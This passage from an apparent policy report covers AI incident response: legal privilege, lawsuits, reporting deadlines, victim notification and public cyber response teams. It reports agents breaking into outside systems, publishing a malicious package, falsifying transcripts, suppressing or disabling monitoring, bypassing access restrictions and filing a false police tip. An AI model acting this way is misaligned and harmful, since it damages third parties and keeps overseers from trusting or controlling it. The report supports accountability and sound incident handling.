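A frontier developer may be closer to Target's position than an ordinary victim is. OpenAI had already agreed to an investigation for the public when it invited METR and Redwood, and mandatory investigations would put every developer in that position. Counsel could then add a small second inquiry limited to legal questions. Besides costing money, the second inquiry might need the same few AI specialists as the first, and each extra person with access to transcripts or models would increase the risk of a leak. Counsel's team could reduce the overlap by using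 the first team's evidence and repeating only the tests it needs.

### What lawyers leave unwritten

Both 2023 studies report 69 interviews, apparently the same ones, so they should count as one body of evidence. The researchers spoke to 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from insurance and five others between 2020 and 2022. In the second stage, they interviewed 40 people, including 23 lawyers, mainly about legal practice, and compared the lawyers' answers on a fixed set of topics. They also sent participants a summary and asked them to correct it.

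All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written final report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. One lawyer said that about three quarters of their cases had produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter now did.

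Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. A former investigator described spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because a client might adopt only some of them, and a plaintiff could later cite the rest as evidence of negligence.

Even employees of the breached company may learn little. Some lawyers brought technical staff into a call to answer a question and then asked them to leave. Investigators said that this made it harder for IT departments to fix problems and argue for funding, and one noted that a list of 7,000 internet addresses can't be given to a client orally. Insurers and regulators learn even less. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims, and a regulator who asked for reports "half-heartedly"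 said that usually none existed.

Most of the lawyers, however, thought that a client could follow spoken recommendations just as well, and some dismissed written ones as boilerplate or advertising for the forensic firm's other services. The researchers did not test who was right. Interviews cannot show how common a practice is across the industry, and participants had an interest in defending their own professions. Measuring how much secrecy harms security would require comparing later breaches at similar companies with and without written reports. But lawyers' accounts of their own standard practice are good evidence that many findings are never written down.

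### Lawsuits against AI developers

OpenAI was already facing legal demands before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident. Associated Press (2026) reported in June that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its chatbot's users, and Florida sued the company that month. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered it to produce documents for an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice (2026) announced another subpoena, in an investigation that covered the Hugging Face incident.

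California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it engaged in unfair business practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state seeks court-ordered changes and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

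California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This does not show that OpenAI relied on privilege, since companies also dispute how much a subpoena covers. OpenAI says it published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

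The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing the company's report that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Publishing less, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would have widened the difference between 27 and more than 80 incidents, which supports the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI may have counted different things in the two totals, which is a good reason to define an incident before publishing any count.

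No court has settled these questions for a control incident, but if the US decisions on data breaches are a guide, courts might treat a developer's records roughly as follows.

| Material | Likely treatment in a US lawsuit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, tool-call records and training records | Opponents can usually obtain them | They record facts and exist for business reasons |
| Notes from onboarding and drills | Opponents can usually obtain them | The developer did not yet expect a particular lawsuit |
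| Root-cause report by a retained firm | Doubtful protection | The developer needs it to repair the system |
| Tests that counsel orders to assess a claim | Probably protected, unless an opponent shows substantial need | The prospect of litigation is the reason for the tests |
| Counsel's memo on liability | Protected | It gives legal advice |

Frontier developers will probably find it harder than most companies to protect a root-cause report from disclosure. Their safety frameworks and the October guidance give them reasons to investigate control incidents even if nobody sues, so a court could easily decide that they would have written the report anyway. OpenAI also told the public that CrowdStrike had checked its findings. In 2019, a court counted a similar announcement against the dental insurer Dominion, which had publicised its hiring of Mandiant, though few courts have mentioned this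 factor.

Opponents may also have a better argument for overriding work-product protection. After an ordinary breach, they seldom need the defendant's analysis because they can obtain the logs and hire their own expert. But if counsel's consultants restarted an agent 300 times to see how often it broke into a server, an opponent could not repeat the tests without access to the model. Developers should expect that a judge might make them choose between disclosing the results and letting the opponent's expert run supervised tests.

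### The case for secrecy

Investigators need to be able to discuss theories privately, because some will turn out to be wrong. One lawyer described a chief executive who concluded that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the incident had begun earlier. In another case, a preliminary report accused the company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". Lawyers fear that a jury will remember such statements even if the final evidence does not support them. People investigating AI incidents will also have many wrong theories, because a model's behaviour can have several plausible causes, and some take weeks to test.

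A fair trial also requires some secrecy. A defendant cannot honestly assess the weaknesses in its case if its opponents will read the assessment, and an engineer might not tell counsel about a mistake if the conversation will appear in a complaint. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that growing litigation and regulatory oversight are straining privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's effort to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had itself been attacked.

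These are good reasons to protect early theories and legal advice, but much weaker reasons to hide a tested account of what an agent did. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some breach lawyers exaggerate the risk of litigation because their central role depends on it.

### Lost lessons

Secrecy about causes can do more damage in AI because several developers train similar agents and test them in similar ways. OpenAI's spokesperson said California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If other labs do face the same challenge, they could use OpenAI's findings. A developer that learns how another company's agents escaped a test can check its own environment the same day, but its engineers will not learn which settings to check from a phone call between lawyers.

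Spoken reports are also a poor record of experiments. Engineers who want to check a fix later need the exact prompts, model version and settings. If the investigators described these only in a meeting, the engineers may have to repeat the work, which is possible only if the old model is still available.

The most instructive incidents are also the most likely to go unrecorded. Lawyers told the researchers that they were more willing to request a report when the client had strong security, and less willing when an investigation had found serious failures. Someone who learned about AI incidents only from voluntary reports could therefore conclude that developers' safeguards fail mainly because of bad luck.

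### A separate factual report

One remedy that requires no change in the law is for developers to have investigators write a factual report for engineers, regulators and other readers, while counsel gives legal advice in a separate document. The report would include the timeline, the models and instructions involved, the agents' actions, the test results and the gaps in the evidence. It would leave out opinions on whether the company was negligent.

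The developer would give up little by doing this, because courts are already reluctant to protect factual reports. Some lawyers prepare separate documents for regulators for the same reason. But the separation has to be real, because if counsel removes every embarrassing cause from the factual report, it will be useless to engineers, and an opponent who finds the original wording will have a stronger case.

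Leaving recommendations out of the report prevents opponents in a lawsuit from using it to list repairs the developer never made, but it also deprives engineers of the report's most useful part. The developer could record its response to each recommendation, including its reasons for rejecting any. Opponents might obtain that record, but the developer could more easily defend a decision it had explained than a repair it had skipped without explanation.

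### Legal protection for early disclosure

US law already offers limited protection for some reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 both provide that certain disclosures to the federal government do not waive privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that these laws are too narrow and do not encourage companies to investigate or write anything down. The laws might also not cover an agent's misbehaviour inside a developer's own test, since that may not be a cybersecurity incident.

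Earlier proposals would have created a privilege for cybersecurity work in general. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2019) suggested a qualified privilege that opponents could overcome by showing substantial need. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect only the response to an incident, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure discourages companies from preparing. Their privilege would cover internal communications as well as outside experts, would not require a lawyer's involvement, and would still apply after a company shared the protected material with insurers and regulators. They would also require companies to disclose standard forensic evidence, so that victims could still prove their case.

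That second half is essential for AI. Without it, a developer could put the only convincing explanation of an incident into a privileged report and leave victims with millions of lines of transcripts. Lawmakers could start with a protection narrower than a full privilege. For example, they could bar opponents from using a developer's good-faith account from the first thirty days as an admission of fault, but still let them use logs, later findings and false statements. This would encourage early warnings with little harm to victims, although courts would have to decide what counts as good faith. GovAI's proposal to run trials of such protection is sensible because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose.

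### Publication terms agreed in advance

A developer can also commit before an incident to what it will publish. Its agreement with investigators could list the facts that the public report must contain, set a deadline and limit redactions to reasons such as personal data, unpatched flaws and trade secrets. The developer would sign without knowing whether the next incident would embarrass it, which would reduce the bias towards publishing flattering reports. Counsel would help write these terms but would have no right to cancel publication.

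The agreement would be strong evidence that the report had a public purpose, so the developer should assume it could not withhold the report in court. It should keep counsel's advice under a separate contract with separate staff. It should also get its insurer's consent beforehand, because an insurer that covers lawsuits may object to publication during an incident. A private agreement cannot override a court order or a police request to delay, so the terms should specify who may grant a delay and when it ends.

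## Communications and notice to victims, authorities and the public

Investigators take weeks to report, but a company whose systems an AI agent has entered needs to change its passwords much sooner. Somebody has to find that company, convince it that the call is genuine and explain what to do, while regulators and reporters are also asking questions. A communications partner is an outside firm that prepares for this work and helps carry it out. Insurers' panels list such firms as public relations consultants, but in an AI incident much of their most useful work would be reaching victims.

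### What the partner prepares

The first thing to prepare is a contact list. On a Friday in July 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The following Monday, it set out to notify all three. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Thursday, it had reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

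The partner can list contacts for regulators, cloud hosts and large customers. No developer can list every company its agents might encounter, so for the others the partner can write down a search order, such as the security contact on the company's website, then its hosting provider, then the switchboard. Someone who rings to say that an AI model has broken into your database sounds like a fraudster, so the developer's own website should already carry a number the recipient can ring to check.

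Sometimes the developer does not know how many victims there are. In one of the July cases, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not identified beforehand. Tracing the owners of the other machines takes longer than telephoning one firm, and the developer may need help from the download site's operator.

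The partner also sets up backup channels, because an agent with access to the company's chat or email could read the discussion about how to stop it. Separate phones and accounts are enough if staff have tested them. A reporting line for outsiders is useful only if the person who answers can get someone, day or night, to search agents' logs for a particular time and network address.

Notices drafted in advance save time if they have blanks for what a victim needs: the times of the intrusion, the accounts and data involved, the steps to take now, a named contact and the time of the next update. The first notice should not explain why the agent did it, because victims can change their passwords without knowing and an early explanation may be wrong. OpenAI's July explanation of its agents' motive in the Hugging Face break-in turned out to be mostly wrong. The notice should also use a web address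 that people already know. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax created a new address for breach victims, and its own support staff then sent some of them to an imitation.

Victim support means practical help, such as paying for the victim's forensic firm or for replacing stolen credentials. Data breach laws may also require the victim to notify its own customers, and it can't start notifying them until the developer has told it what the agent took.

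Finally, the partner records who received which version of the facts, so that corrections reach the same people. Anthropic had to issue a correction within weeks. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found this fourth case in August, widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and published the correction on 9 September. A notice is easier to correct if it reports "three incidents found so far" rather than "three incidents".

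### Deadlines in law

Five sets of rules matter most to a frontier developer with American and European business.

| Rule | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in the 24-hour case a suitable authority such as the police |
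| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | The same, with cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same |
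| US securities rules | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | Investors, and so the public |

California's incident report is short. According to the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it includes the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

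New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, which would have covered a model acting on its own initiative if that behavior was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments replaced most of that definition with California's but kept the bill's shorter deadline. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act still gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for what an incident report contains.

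The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines that the AI Act leaves open. Developers that sign it make a first report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

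The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, adopted in 2023, covers incidents that endanger a listed company's own systems or the information on them. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's server might therefore have nothing to file, although the victim might have to file if it is a listed company. The rule already applies to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026.

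None of the five requires the developer to tell the victim. No deadline starts before the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can take three months to notice one without missing a deadline.

### Why Hugging Face was reportable in Brussels and not in Sacramento

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes, and the same condition applies to tampering with or stealing the model's weights. A third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds major property damage to the loss-of-control category, but the statute counts property damage only towards the $1 billion threshold.) The break-in at Hugging Face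 injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

The fourth kind, which came closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer judges first whether it does.

In the EU, a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code even if no one is hurt, which is probably the simplest explanation of why OpenAI notified the authorities there. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, agrees that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The rules have at least two weak points. The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer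 that has not signed the code could argue that a break-in with modest damage falls outside it. The act also regulates models on the European market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

In November California sued OpenAI under other laws over an incident that SB 53, the state's AI safety law, had not required the company to report. The state's first annual summary may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026 for the same reason. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself had asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment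 report on carrying out SB 53, that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Lowering the reporting threshold to cover any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system would be a good start.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described less serious cases. In some, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or a login token. In others, it had submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

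In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on the Philadelphia police department's site on unsolved murders. The model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but did not mention forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The tip ended up in spam and never reached a detective.

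The other forms were visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form but used the real one when the copy failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them.

| | False tip | Visa forms | July break-ins, for comparison |
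|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August | April at the earliest |
| Anthropic finds it | 28 September | Late September | 24 July |
| Anthropic tells the affected body | 7 October | 8 October | 27 July, reaching two of three |
| Anthropic tells the public | 9 October | 9 October | 30 July |

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, nine more to tell the police and two more to tell the public. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The first visa form went unnoticed for at least four months.

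A communications partner could have shortened only the nine days. In July Anthropic had contacted victims within one working day of finding break-ins, so taking seven working days to contact a police department with a public telephone number was slow. Some of that time may have gone into checking transcripts for similar cases, but Anthropic could have made a first call to the police while the checks continued. A call on 29 September would still have come 73 days after the tip, instead of 81. An inbound line would not have helped, since nobody at the police department knew about the tip.

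Reducing the 72 days is a job for a technical partner. If outside reviewers had read a random tenth of the transcripts, and each form came from a separate run, they would have had an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 19 visa applications from August (1 − 0.9^19), but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the single tip. An automatic alert whenever an agent submits a form to an outside website would have caught both. Anthropic had written in July that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped expose the break-ins sooner.

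Anthropic told the police two days before it told the public, which seems about right. The police had time to check their records, and they issued their own statement, which CBS News covered in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Withholding names is a sensible default because a victim may have an unpatched flaw or a worried public of its own, and a victim that wants to speak publicly can still do so.

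The White House's response went further than the statutes. A task force statement quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" and remediation for those affected. The statement set no penalty for companies that failed to comply.

### A proposed 72-hour timeline

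The timeline below is a proposal that no law or industry standard requires. It adapts an early-stage scheme that a writer posted on an online forum in August 2026 to invite criticism. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer discovers that an agent in a test has copied staff passwords from a parts supplier's server.

| Time since discovery | Who hears | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| At once, if anyone may get hurt | Police or a public safety agency | The danger and how to reduce it |
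| First hour | Response lead, counsel and communications partner, over the backup channel | An agent entered an outside system. Keep all logs. No explanation yet |
| Hours 1 to 4 | The supplier's security contact, by telephone | Times, accounts and addresses, which passwords to change, and a number that someone always answers |
| Hours 4 to 24 | Companies whose systems those passwords open, and whoever runs the test environment | The same technical facts, without the supplier's name unless it agrees |
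| Hours 24 to 48 | Regulators whose threshold the incident meets or may meet | A first report that separates what staff observed from what they infer, and lists missing evidence |
| Hours 48 to 72 | The supplier, then the public | What happened in outline, whether the tests have stopped, who is investigating and when the next update will come |
| Hour 72 | Everyone who had an earlier notice | Corrections, and what is still unknown |

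The separation of observation from inference and most of the contents of the public notice come from the forum scheme. Under that scheme, details that could help someone repeat the attack would go only to people who need them for repairs, and any other secrecy would require a specific reason and a later review. The scheme's main weakness is that it concentrates on the laboratory, outside evaluators, officials and the public, and hardly mentions the company whose server the agent entered. The call in the first four hours is an addition to the scheme.

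That call will sometimes be a false alarm. The supplier would then have changed some passwords unnecessarily, which is a minor inconvenience compared with leaving stolen ones in use for two days. Going public within 72 hours is harder to justify. The supplier may not have fixed the vulnerability, or the police may want more time, and in either case the developer should wait and record who asked for the delay. Anthropic took six days from discovery to publication in July and eleven in the case of the tip, so three days would be demanding but not unreasonable.

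### Timing, wording and trust

Research on crisis communication suggests that companies gain by announcing bad news themselves. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found in an experiment that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed a crisis before someone else did. *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies, Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) found that an organisation that spoke first could simply give the facts, whereas one that spoke second needed an apology or something similar to protect its reputation. These experiments used invented crises and measured opinions of the company, so they are weak evidence on whether early disclosure helps victims.

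Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) measured harm more directly in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They used the fact that American states adopted breach notification laws in different years to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent on average. The effect is modest, perhaps because a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it.

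*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) analysed 161 data breach notifications and found them long and hard to read. Many played down the chance that the recipient was affected and buried the steps to take in long paragraphs. An AI developer could be even vaguer, since "unintended model behaviour" could describe anything from a spelling mistake to a computer break-in. A developer could test its drafts cheaply by giving two versions to IT staff at friendly companies and counting how many readers of each version identify the right password to change.

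### Reputation at the victims' expense

The developer pays the communications firm, so the firm will probably want to show that the coverage was mild. This can be compatible with victims' interests, since speaking first helps the company and gets the warning out. But the client may also benefit from giving a vague count of victims, saying "no evidence of misuse" when nobody has looked, or waiting a few days for a quieter news cycle, while stolen credentials stay in use. Friday releases always raise suspicion of such tactics, but the Friday release of Anthropic's October report is poor evidence of bad faith because Anthropic had already told the police and the State Department.

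Lawyers, like publicists, may discourage a candid account because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs can use it too. Matias and Zhang recommend strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting. A communications contract could apply these standards by forbidding anyone to delay a victim's notice for the sake of publicity, requiring engineers to approve every factual statement, and ensuring that the communications firm's pay does not depend on press coverage. The developer would also keep each draft and the reasons for any change, although opponents in a lawsuit might obtain these records.

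The developer still has to enforce these terms against a firm that is trying to please it. A simpler safeguard is to keep the firm out of the first call to the victim. A security engineer with authority to share the logs can make that call, using the contact list the firm prepared, before anyone has drafted a public statement.

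## Public response teams in cybersecurity

A developer can warn only the victims it has found. When one fault affects thousands of organisations, somebody has to collect their reports, work out what the reports have in common and warn everyone else. Governments and technical communities have run teams for this work since 1988. Most of these teams have less power than people expect.

### From the Morris worm to national teams

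On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm within days, but they had trouble sharing what they found because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. On the first night, a friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping the worm, but few administrators saw them in time.

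Within weeks DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a telephone hotline and contacts among technical experts, but no authority over anyone's network. Other organisations soon set up teams too, but the teams struggled to coordinate when another worm spread through computers at NASA and elsewhere in October 1989. The following year they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association that now has several hundred member teams around the world. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information.

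National response teams became standard later. The US Department of Homeland Security launched US-CERT in 2003. Congress created CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, in 2018, and it took over US-CERT's work. A 2016 EU directive required every member state to have at least one team.

### What the teams can and cannot do

Public response teams mostly receive reports, compare them and pass on warnings. Under current EU law, an important company that suffers a serious incident must send an early warning within 24 hours. The national team then replies, within another 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and any practical advice the company requested.

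Some teams also travel to help other countries. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence describes a mission to Moldova during the first round of a presidential election, when experts from eight EU countries examined the government's systems for weaknesses. Moldova's cybersecurity service had requested their help.

A public team usually can't enter a company's systems without permission, and few teams have the staff to rebuild them. The response to the Conficker worm in 2009 shows how a coordinated effort can leave the damage unrepaired. A group of companies, researchers and internet registries blocked the web addresses the worm used to receive instructions, so its makers largely lost control of it. But millions of computers stayed infected for years because the group had no way to clean them.

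Courts can sometimes authorise more. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete intruders' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States without first asking the owners. It left the owners to patch the flaw that had let the intruders in and to look for other malicious software.

### Asking for help in the United States

Under a 2016 presidential directive, CISA handles "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. The FBI handles "threat response", which means collecting evidence and pursuing whoever is responsible. The affected company remains in charge of its own recovery.

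A company can call CISA's round-the-clock line or an FBI field office, and each should bring in the other. CISA's help is free, but its staff need a company's consent to look at its systems. After a ransomware attack in 2021, Colonial Pipeline called the FBI and hired Mandiant. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted CISA, and that the agency got involved only because the FBI told it about the attack.

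Federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and CISA can order them to fix vulnerabilities. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tell them to arrange "surge support" in advance, with assigned roles, and to plan how they will share evidence with law enforcement. The incident playbook covers malicious activity and excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour. An agency whose own AI agent did damage without an attacker might therefore have no procedure to follow.

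CISA's authority over companies is about to grow. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was finalising a regulation under the 2022 incident reporting law. That law will require critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, and will let CISA subpoena companies that don't. These powers will get CISA information sooner but won't increase the number of responders it can send.

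CISA also lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026). One employee told Cybersecurity Dive that about 1,000 people had left and around 2,200 remained, not counting contractors, many of whom had also left. The president's 2027 budget then proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more posts, as Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

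The administration has since partly changed course. In late June the homeland security secretary promised to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that operational teams and regional staff have priority. By the employee's figures, refilling all 600 jobs would still leave CISA about an eighth smaller than before. In November the president nominated Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive, to lead CISA, which had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. LoSapio avoided questions about budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing.

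Headcount is a poor guide to how much help a victim would get. A company needs to know how many response teams CISA could send out on the same day. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* quotes lawmakers complaining that little is known about how the cuts have affected CISA's services. Until CISA can say how many teams it could send, a frontier developer should plan to use CISA for warning other victims and to hire its hands-on responders elsewhere.

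### Engaging private responders in advance

Governments also rely on private firms, and can do much of the work of choosing and contracting them before an incident. Britain, the United States and the EU each do this differently.

| | UK assurance scheme | US purchase agreements | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any organisation | Government bodies | National authorities, EU bodies and some non-EU countries |
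| Who pays the responder | The customer | The agency | The EU |
| What exists beforehand | A list of vetted firms | Terms for placing orders | Vetted firms, contracts and some reserved help |
| Promised speed | First response within an hour | Depends on the order | Decision within 48 hours |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, vets cyber incident response firms, and customers hire them directly. *NCSC CIR Standard Level*, published by CREST, an industry body that helps run the vetting scheme, says the NCSC recommends assured firms to every UK organisation, from small companies to central government. The NCSC added the lower of the scheme's two levels in 2023 to enlarge the pool of assured providers. That level covers the attacks most organisations are likely to face.

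Firms at the upper level have to handle sophisticated, long-running intrusions. Under NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme* (2024), they must respond within an hour, including to new customers, and team members must be travelling within one working day of formal engagement. They must also supply monitoring software within 24 hours and be able to install it on about 5,000 devices. The standard requires them to be able to work with outside counsel, under several countries' laws and alongside a police investigation.

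Two of the scheme's smaller rules would suit a frontier developer well. A firm must get the customer's informed consent before changing its systems, and it can't insist on its own tools if the customer's are good enough. A developer could therefore refuse to install outside software alongside its model weights. But the standard does not test whether a firm can investigate an AI model, and listing a firm does not reserve its responders' time for any customer. The NCSC vouches for responders' skills but does not pay for extra responders, so there may be too few if many customers call at once.

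The US government makes greater use of blanket purchase agreements, which, like Hawaii's no-fee agreement, settle the terms in advance without reserving anyone's time. CISA's *Situational Awareness and Incident Response* describes agreements of that name, but despite their name, the products it lists are tools for mapping networks, scanning for flaws and checking configurations. An agency that needs people has to use another arrangement, such as GSA's Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services.

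### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU went further and paid for some of the help in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of private responders for significant and large-scale incidents. The European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve, according to the Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). The money comes from a programme that runs from 2025 to 2027. Spread evenly over three years and 27 member states, it amounts to about €440,000 per country per year, enough for several ordinary retainers but not for a long response to a major attack.

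Companies can't request help from the Reserve directly. If ransomware shuts down a hospital in Slovakia, the hospital contacts the national response team, which must first do what it can. If that is not enough, the team applies through Slovakia's official contact point. The act requires the application to describe the victim, the likely impact, the help needed and the measures already taken. ENISA must answer within 48 hours. If several requests arrive together, it ranks them by the severity of the incident, the importance of the victim and the risk of spread across borders. If requests rank equally, those from member states come first. The responder then signs an agreement with the national team, and sometimes with the hospital too, using ENISA's template.

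The Reserve may take 48 hours to decide on a request, which is a long time in a fast attack. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, so a victim that applied in the first hour might not have received a decision until the attack was four-fifths over. The Reserve is better suited to recovery, or to an intrusion that a national team has contained but cannot fully investigate. It also serves only listed critical sectors, so an AI developer would not qualify merely by training models, though one that ran data centres or cloud services might.

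Providers must show that their staff are competent and honest, that they can protect classified information and that their ownership does not create conflicts of interest. Some countries also require security clearances. ENISA checks whether EU countries or their citizens ultimately control each firm. *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) counts 47 firms that passed. The ownership rule protects sensitive information, but it could keep out an American firm with rare expertise in frontier models. The act allows exceptions when European firms lack the necessary skills and the security risk is proportionate.

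Providers can convert unused response services into preparedness services such as exercises and training. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) records 145 services in 2025 under the Reserve and the programme that preceded it. Of these, 129 were preparedness work, such as penetration tests and exercises, and 16 were incident response retainers. ENISA supported only four incidents that year, one of them through the Reserve. Users gave the response service a perfect satisfaction score, which is encouraging but weak evidence given so few incidents.

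The Reserve's first deployment was to Moldova, before its parliamentary elections of 28 September 2025. The Council of the EU had authorised support on 14 July, more than ten weeks before the vote, but ENISA did not yet have a suitable contract. It used an emergency procurement procedure because the normal deadlines and ownership checks would have taken too long. ENISA reports that the Reserve became fully operational only at the beginning of 2026.

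In *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections*, Pup calls the elections a turning point for the EU. They were certainly a political turning point, but it is hard to tell how much the responders achieved. On election day, a flood of traffic led the authorities to block a hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline. The disruption might have been much worse without outside help, or about the same. In 2026, ENISA told Pisonero Hernández that it could not disclose details of the Reserve's services or users (*European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*). Some secrecy protects victims, but an anonymous annual table of response times and outcomes would do no harm.

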